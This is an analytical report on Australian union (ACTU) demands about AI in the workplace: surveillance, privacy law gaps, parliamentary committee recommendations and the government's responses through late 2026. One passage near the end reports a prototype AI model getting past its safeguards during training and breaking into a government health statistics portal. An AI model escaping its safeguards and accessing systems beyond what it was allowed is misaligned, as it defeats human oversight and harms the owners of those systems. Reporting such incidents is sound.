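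In its own evidence to the House committee, the Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024) listed uses of algorithmic management ranging from enforcing schedules to analysing workers' emotional state. It also distinguished between legitimate, context-dependent and illegitimate surveillance. In the council's view, surveillance is legitimate when it covers processes, property or safety and produces no data about particular workers. Monitoring the performance of a person or team is context-dependent, because the results could help with training or lead to unwarranted discipline. Surveillance becomes illegitimate when the employer draws conclusions about matters outside the job, such as someone's health, private life or union activity.

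The case for some monitoring is strong, and the committee accepted that lawful monitoring with proper oversight helps businesses run safely and efficiently. Monitoring can also deter bullying and sexual harassment. It is harder to judge when safety depends on watching individuals. Toll Transport, for example, installed cameras in vehicles to detect tired or distracted drivers. The data are useful only if they identify the driver, so the cameras do not fit the council's definition of legitimate surveillance. The committee objected that infrared beams shone into drivers' eyes for up to 12 hours, despite limited research on the health effects. It also presented the cameras as an example of technology that encourages risk-taking, even though they are meant to detect tired drivers.

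In its evidence to the House inquiry, the Australia Institute (2024), a think tank, cited international reviews showing that employers had mostly used algorithmic systems to control workers rather than enable them. Those findings are a reason to expect misuse, but they don't show whether a particular camera is justified.

Amazon, which the French data protection authority had fined €32 million for excessively intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers, told the senators that it would support "reasonable limits regarding surveillance". It said that it did not use the technology in question in Australia. The ACTU Congress had also asked for "reasonable limits", but the phrase seems too vague to commit either of them to much.

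### The gap for employee records

Workers who object to how their employer handles their data have little federal law to rely on. HSF Kramer's *Australian Privacy Act Review Report* (2023) explains that the Privacy Act exempts private employers for acts directly related to a current or former employment relationship, and for the records they hold about it. On that wording, a large company may have stricter duties towards an applicant it never hired than towards its own employees.

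When the government first applied the Privacy Act to the private sector, it exempted employee records because it thought they were "more properly a matter for workplace relations legislation", according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Location of privacy provisions concerning employee records*. But the House committee found that the Fair Work Act mainly requires employers to keep records, and does not protect the privacy of their contents. Some states and territories have surveillance laws, which vary.

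The House committee concluded that employers need consent to collect worker data but that there are "no limits" on how they may use it afterwards. This slightly overstates the position, because an employer still cannot use the data to discriminate unlawfully. But a worker who gives a fingerprint to clock on has little say under federal law if her employer later finds another use for it.

The ALRC recommended removing the exemption and protecting employee records in the Privacy Act. A review of the Act that reported in 2023 also concluded that private-sector employees needed better protection, but left its form to further consultation. The National Law Review's *Breaking down Privacy Act Review Report 2* reports that employers wanted to keep or even strengthen the exemption, while employee representatives wanted reform. Employers do need to use some records without consent, such as a suspect's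 attendance records when investigating theft. That would justify an exception for investigations, which is much narrower than exempting nearly everything in a personnel file.

### What the House committee recommended

The House committee went further than the senators on all these subjects. According to the Parliament of Australia, its main recommendations were:

- Recommendation 11: review the Privacy Act and Fair Work Act in order to ban high-risk uses of worker data and the sale of workers' personal data to third parties, require meaningful consultation on surveillance, and let the Fair Work Commission handle privacy disputes
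- Recommendation 12: work with the states and territories on better protection against excessive surveillance, and prohibit technological surveillance in relation to a protected attribute, such as pregnancy or political opinion
- Recommendation 13: develop a code of practice on the safety risks of AI and automated decision-making, with limits on their use to reduce harm to mental health
- Recommendation 15: make organisations disclose their use of these systems, create a right to an explanation, and ban final decisions without any human oversight
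- Recommendation 18: strengthen employers' duty to consult on major workplace changes "before, during, and after the introduction of new technology"

Recommendation 18 would change less than it appears to. An employer that decided to buy a system in March, consulted in April and switched it on in June would have consulted before introducing the system but after deciding to buy it. The committee evidently wanted more, since it wrote that consultation should help determine "whether change is necessary". It also kept the phrase "major workplace changes" without settling whether introducing AI counts as one, although it had identified that uncertainty.

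The code of practice would make the safety duty more concrete, because courts can treat such a code as evidence of what is reasonably practicable. If the code limited picking rates, for example, an injured worker could cite that limit as evidence that the warehouse's target was too high, instead of having to argue the point without a set standard.

The proposed limits on data are the most open to objection. The committee wanted to ban high-risk uses of data, including "disclosures to technology developers". Read literally, this ban could stop a small café from using an online payroll service whose developer stores staff details. Banning developers from using the data to train or sell other products would address the committee's main concern with much less disruption to employers.

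In *New report on AI recommends stronger rights and protections for workers* (2025), the ACTU welcomed the proposals on consultation, surveillance and data. HR Leader, a workplace news site, reported that the business lobby's objections concerned productivity as well as innovation. The committee had acknowledged that consultation imposes significant costs on businesses but thought it necessary, and suggested that the Fair Work Commission and the Fair Work Ombudsman, the workplace regulator, could help. It also recommended that the government consider whether the two agencies had the resources to do so.

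## What the government accepted and what became law

The committees could only advise, so an ACTU request could succeed at one stage and fail at the next. A committee might repeat the ACTU's argument in its report, or go further and recommend action. The government might then accept the recommendation, and parliament might pass a law. Only a law changes what an employer must do, though people call all of these steps "adopting" a proposal.

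The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. It covers only federal law, since the states make their own rules on matters such as workplace surveillance.

| ACTU request | Repeated by a committee | Recommended by a committee | Accepted by the government | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A binding AI law | Both | Both, in different forms | Only for frontier AI developers and large data centres | No; bill planned for early 2027 |
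| High-risk status for AI at work | Both | Both | No | No |
| A National AI Authority | In part | No | In part: a coordinating office and a planned regulator | No |
| Consultation before employers introduce AI | Both | House | In principle, with no new duty | Older duties only |
| An explanation of automated decisions | House | House | Under consideration | General notice in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 |
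| Limits on workplace surveillance | Both | House | No commitment | No specific limit |
| Safety law applied to AI | Both | Both | Yes, through existing duties | Older duties only |

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, fifteen months after proposing mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Under the Plan it would instead rely on existing laws, including those on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and work, and each regulator would deal with AI in its own area.

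The Plan's approach looks a little like Option 1 in the 2024 consultation paper, but the Plan kept the existing laws and left out the guardrails. It was closer to the Coalition senators' dissent, which wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, than to the majority report that Labor's own senators had signed.

The change made the argument about high-risk AI largely pointless for the ACTU, because the label no longer imposed any duties. Both committees had worked on a definition that would include AI used at work.

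### The reply to the Senate report

The Australian Government (2026) responded to the senators in March 2026, sixteen months after they reported. It grouped their recommendations into seven themes without marking any as accepted or rejected. "AI safety and regulation" covered the recommendations for an AI Act, a definition of high-risk AI and the inclusion of work in that definition. The government's response under that theme did not mention the guardrails or the definition. It effectively refused the AI Act by saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI.

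The government committed $29.8 million over four years to an AI Safety Institute. The institute tests the most advanced AI models and advises ministers and regulators on whether the law is keeping up. It "will not be a regulator", so a worker could not bring it a complaint about her roster.

The government responded more favourably to Recommendation 7, which called for consultation on whether AI at work needed more regulation. It promised to continue tripartite talks with employers and unions, and to review whether workplace laws protected people from harm. The recommendation was easy to accept because talks don't commit anyone to a result.

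The government also wrote that workers should "share in governance and in gains, through wages, equity, skills and security", which is very close to what Mitchell had told the House inquiry. The measures it listed were mostly about skills, such as a million free places on a short online course. It did not explain how higher productivity would lead to higher pay.

### The reply to the House report

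The government tabled its reply to the House committee on 1 April 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Australian Government Responses*. It again answered by theme, in three parts, and did not give a separate verdict on any of the 21 recommendations. It listed one recommendation in all three parts. The committee had asked the government to classify employment AI as high-risk and adopt the guardrails, but the reply does not directly address either request.

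On the other recommendations that matter most to the ACTU, the Australian Government took these positions:

- **Worker data and privacy (Recommendation 11):** It was still considering what changes the Privacy Act needed.
- **Surveillance (Recommendation 12):** The power to regulate it generally stays with the states and territories. The government named existing laws in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory.
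- **A code of practice on AI and safety (Recommendation 13):** It did not promise one, but said a review of the model safety laws was considering AI.
- **Disclosure, explanations and human oversight (Recommendation 15):** It proposed no new right. Existing duties to consult already supported transparency, it said, and employers remained accountable for their decisions.
- **Earlier consultation (Recommendation 18):** It listed the duties employers already had, and noted that unions could negotiate for more in enterprise agreements.

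The government's best argument was that workplace law applies whatever tool an employer uses. It wrote that an employer "cannot shift liability to AI systems". The ACTU's 2024 Congress had demanded this, and the government said it was already the law.

If a job applicant claims that an employer rejected her because of her age, the Fair Work Act also requires the employer to prove that age was not the reason. An employer that can't explain how its CV scanner works could find this difficult. But the applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can make a claim. It is also less clear how the rule would work if the software marked down older applicants without anyone at the company intending it.

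In its reply, the government expressed more support for consultation than the legal content would suggest. It wrote that workers' voices and union engagement "must guide decisions on technology adoption", and cited OECD case studies in which people often credited consultation for the success of AI projects. It then described councils and working groups where unions, including the ACTU, could put their views to the federal government. These do not help workers such as a cashier whose manager has just bought rostering software.

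The government was more specific about its own staff. The Australian Public Service Commission was working with agencies and unions on guidance for consulting public servants about AI. New contract terms would also make clear that outside suppliers remain responsible for their work when they use AI.

For everyone else, more reviews were under way. The employment department was analysing whether workplace laws could deal with the risks of AI. A House committee had begun an inquiry in November 2025 into whether the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions in the Fair Work Act, still suited the way people work. Another review covered recent laws that protect gig workers.

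### What the official jobs studies measured

In both replies the government relied on evidence that AI was not yet destroying many jobs. Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency that studies the labour market, had estimated that 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation by generative AI. Across the whole workforce, it thought AI could automate about 13% of tasks and assist with about 55%. These figures describe what the technology could do and don't count people who have lost work. The agency also expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away.

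The agency based its analysis on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. (The government dated the capabilities to "late 2025", although the agency had published the study that August.) The leading models of late 2026 can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, which GPT-4 could not do reliably, so the 4% probably underestimates what AI can now automate. The ten-year forecast could still be right, since many employers are slow to change how they work, but the limits of GPT-4 are no longer a good reason to believe it.

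The second study, *AI and Employment in Australia*, came out in July 2026 and covered actual employment up to February of that year. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Australia’s labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, the minister, Amanda Rishworth, said the study had found no large-scale job losses from AI. Employment in software development had grown by 25% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Jobs for people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than jobs for older workers.

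Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 5.6%, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have about 3.7% more jobs. The department thought the gap might reflect changes already under way, and a simple comparison of growth rates can't show whether it does. Unlike the 4% estimate, this study does not depend on what any model can do, but it can only describe the past, so it would miss any effect of models that companies released after February.

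Both studies are about the number of jobs, but much of what the ACTU asked for in 2024 was about how employers treat their workers. Low unemployment doesn't resolve complaints about practices such as keystroke logging.

### Privacy and safety law

The new federal law that most closely matches an ACTU request is a privacy duty that begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they largely automate, and what kinds of personal information they use to make those decisions.

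A job applicant could learn from such a policy that a company screens CVs with software, but not why it rejected hers. The Australian Government was considering a right to request that sort of information, but as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. The duty will probably do even less for existing staff, because the employee records exemption covers much of what private employers do with their data. Parliament passed this law in 2024, before the House committee reported, so the committee's recommendations cannot have led to it.

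In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers promised to consult on further privacy reform. They also listed AI safety at work as one of five priorities for a tripartite forum on AI and employment.

Safety law has moved a little further. In July 2026, Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported new guidance from Safe Work Australia, which advised employers that introducing or changing AI may create new health and safety risks. Such guidance helps careful employers, but it doesn't add to anyone's legal duties.

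The review of the model safety laws came out on 19 October. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it recommended stronger rights to consultation and representation. It also proposed a national strategy on AI, covering surveillance, the way software allocates work, the pace of work and workers' loss of control. Unions had described these hazards to the two committees. These are still only recommendations, and a strategy would not itself oblige a warehouse to lower its picking rate. Ministers would also have to approve any change to the model laws, and each state and territory that uses them would then have to adopt it.

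### The campaign aimed at employers

While it waited for the government, the ACTU tried to get similar results from employers. At a symposium in Parliament House in September 2025, it argued for compulsory AI agreements between employers and staff. It wanted these agreements to cover job security, retraining, transparency and the protection of workers' data. Two ministers gave speeches at the symposium and a third joined a panel.

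In January 2026 the ACTU reached its own agreement with Microsoft. A deal with one supplier may give unions better information about that supplier's products, but it can't require a bank that buys the software to consult its tellers.

A month later the ACTU wrote to employer groups to remind them of the law. The ACTU's *AI* (2026), a release of 27 February, warned of a coordinated response to any employer that failed to consult once it had decided to introduce AI likely to change people's jobs. It added that some union agreements required consultation before the decision. This was more modest than the ACTU's 2024 position, because it accepted that the general duty to consult starts only after the employer has decided.

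Mitchell called consultation "a clear requirement". The House committee had found the law unsettled, and a month after his warning the government wrote only that significant workplace changes "could include" AI. He was probably right about software that will clearly reshape or eliminate a job, but an employer could more easily dispute that requirement for a program that changes a job gradually.

The Australian Services Union has since surveyed workers in the industries it covers. *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) gives the rate of AI use at work as 78.5% and the rate of consultation about it as 33.2%. Some of that gap is lawful, since some of the use will be office staff asking a chatbot to draft an email, but it suggests that consultation was far from routine nine months after the ACTU's warning.

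Some critics on the left thought the union leaders were too comfortable with business. The World Socialist Web Site's *The pro-business record of departing Australian union chiefs McManus and O’Neil* (2026) called the two "the linchpin of capitalist stability". The site is Trotskyist and would say much the same about most union leaders who negotiate with employers, so its criticism is weak evidence about the ACTU's work on AI.

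### The Office of AI and the new regulator

The government turned back towards regulation in July 2026, a change that Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a "significant policy pivot". In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and said he aimed to bring a bill to parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate ministers' work. The standards mainly covered where companies could build data centres and how the centres would get power and water. He also promised artists control over the use of their work to train AI. He wanted AI to create good, secure jobs, but all he said about its role in the workplace was that the employment minister was talking to employers, workers and unions.

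McManus welcomed the speech. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention* (2026), she said unions had called for years for a coordinated policy across government, and "The Office of AI will now do that." Coordination was part of the job the ACTU had wanted a National AI Authority to do. But the office was not a regulator and could not order an employer to do anything.

She also complained that workers had heard big promises about AI but had no guarantee of sharing in the benefits. The government's reply to the House report supports her complaint. In it, the government cited a Productivity Commission estimate that AI could add $116 billion to GDP over a decade, called the estimate highly uncertain, and proposed no way to share the gains.

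McManus said unions did not want to veto technology, "only to veto the harm it could cause". That is milder than the 2024 Congress policy, in which the ACTU claimed a right to reject AI altogether in some occupations. The warehouse could reduce the harm by lowering the picking rate and still keep its software. But if the union thinks analysing workers' emotions is itself the harm, it can veto that harm only by vetoing the software that does the analysis.

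A security breach moved the government further. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Melissa Donnelly, who had by then succeeded McManus as ACTU Secretary, used *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (2026) that month to call for AI licensing and an effective regulator.

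In early November she took the argument to a new parliamentary inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on AI. Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* that Donnelly wanted a regulator that could enforce rules on AI in workplaces. She also wanted the rules in place before large American developers could train models in Australia.

Her main example was National Australia Bank, which had just announced 2,500 job cuts. Donnelly said managers had refused to tell the union whether AI was involved, and the chief executive then denied it in the media. The case supports her complaint about transparency, because staff had to learn the bank's answer from the news, but it does not show that AI cost anyone a job. The House committee's proposal to make employers disclose their use of AI might not have helped much, since a bank can disclose that it uses a system without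 saying whether the system is why it needs fewer people.

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and binding standards for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies that did not comply would face significant penalties. The same day, Albanese said the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, after the breach. The government had taken more than a year to reply to the two committees, and its replies did not clearly accept any of their recommendations.

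The ACTU strongly welcomed the announcement and pointed out that unions had wanted legislated protections and a regulator since 2024. But most of its evidence to the committees was about employers, and the new standards apply to the companies that build the models. If a bank used AI to choose which staff to dismiss, the bank would have no new duties, though the developer might have to let outsiders test the model.

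According to an ACTU release, Qantas said on the day of the announcement that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it used more AI. In the release, the ACTU also called for rights the standards had left out, which would let workers deal with harmful uses of AI by employers.
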